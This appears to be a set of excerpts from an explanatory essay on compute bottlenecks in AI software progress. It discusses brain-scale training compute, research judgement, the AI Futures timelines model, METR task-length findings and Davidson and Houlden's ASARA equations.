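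Undertraining might be less exposed to this bottleneck than other improvements. If a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster that can perform 10²⁸ FLOP in three months could run 10,000 brain-scale training experiments in that period. A tenth of the cluster could run 1,000. If a lifetime of learning instead takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of Carlsmith's range, that tenth would be enough for only ten. So if brains learn with moderate compute, AI researchers could test many brain-like designs at full scale. Measuring how much the brain loses by being undertrained would take more compute, because it requires training learners well beyond a human lifetime.

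### Coders and researchers with good judgement

The model also treats all research labour as one quantity, though some kinds help more than others when compute is scarce. Writing more code for experiments is of little use when the chips are busy, but choosing better experiments gets more information from the same chips. An AI company with unlimited coders could therefore still be short of compute, and exceptionally good judgement about experiments would ease that shortage.

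*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. It puts automated coding about three to five years later than the forecasters' previous model did, largely because it expects AI to speed up research less before that point. For Davidson and Houlden's model, a weaker speed-up before ASARA would leave more of the easy improvements for ASARA to find.

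METR found that public models can complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, which makes a starting point close to Davidson and Houlden's ASARA more plausible. But those models also benefited from growing compute, so their progress can't show how fast software would improve with a fixed stock of chips.

Better judgement about experiments would ease a compute bottleneck. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, making experiments twice as efficient has the same effect as doubling experimental compute, which makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. A 16-fold improvement in efficiency would make it about 2.3 times as fast.

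Measuring r directly would require tracking how much software improves with each doubling of research effort while compute stays fixed. The main estimates instead come from years when the numbers of researchers and chips both grew. A commenter on the online post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* doubted that the proposed experiments were feasible and suggested instead studying what makes real research tasks hard to automate, including AI's need for large amounts of data.
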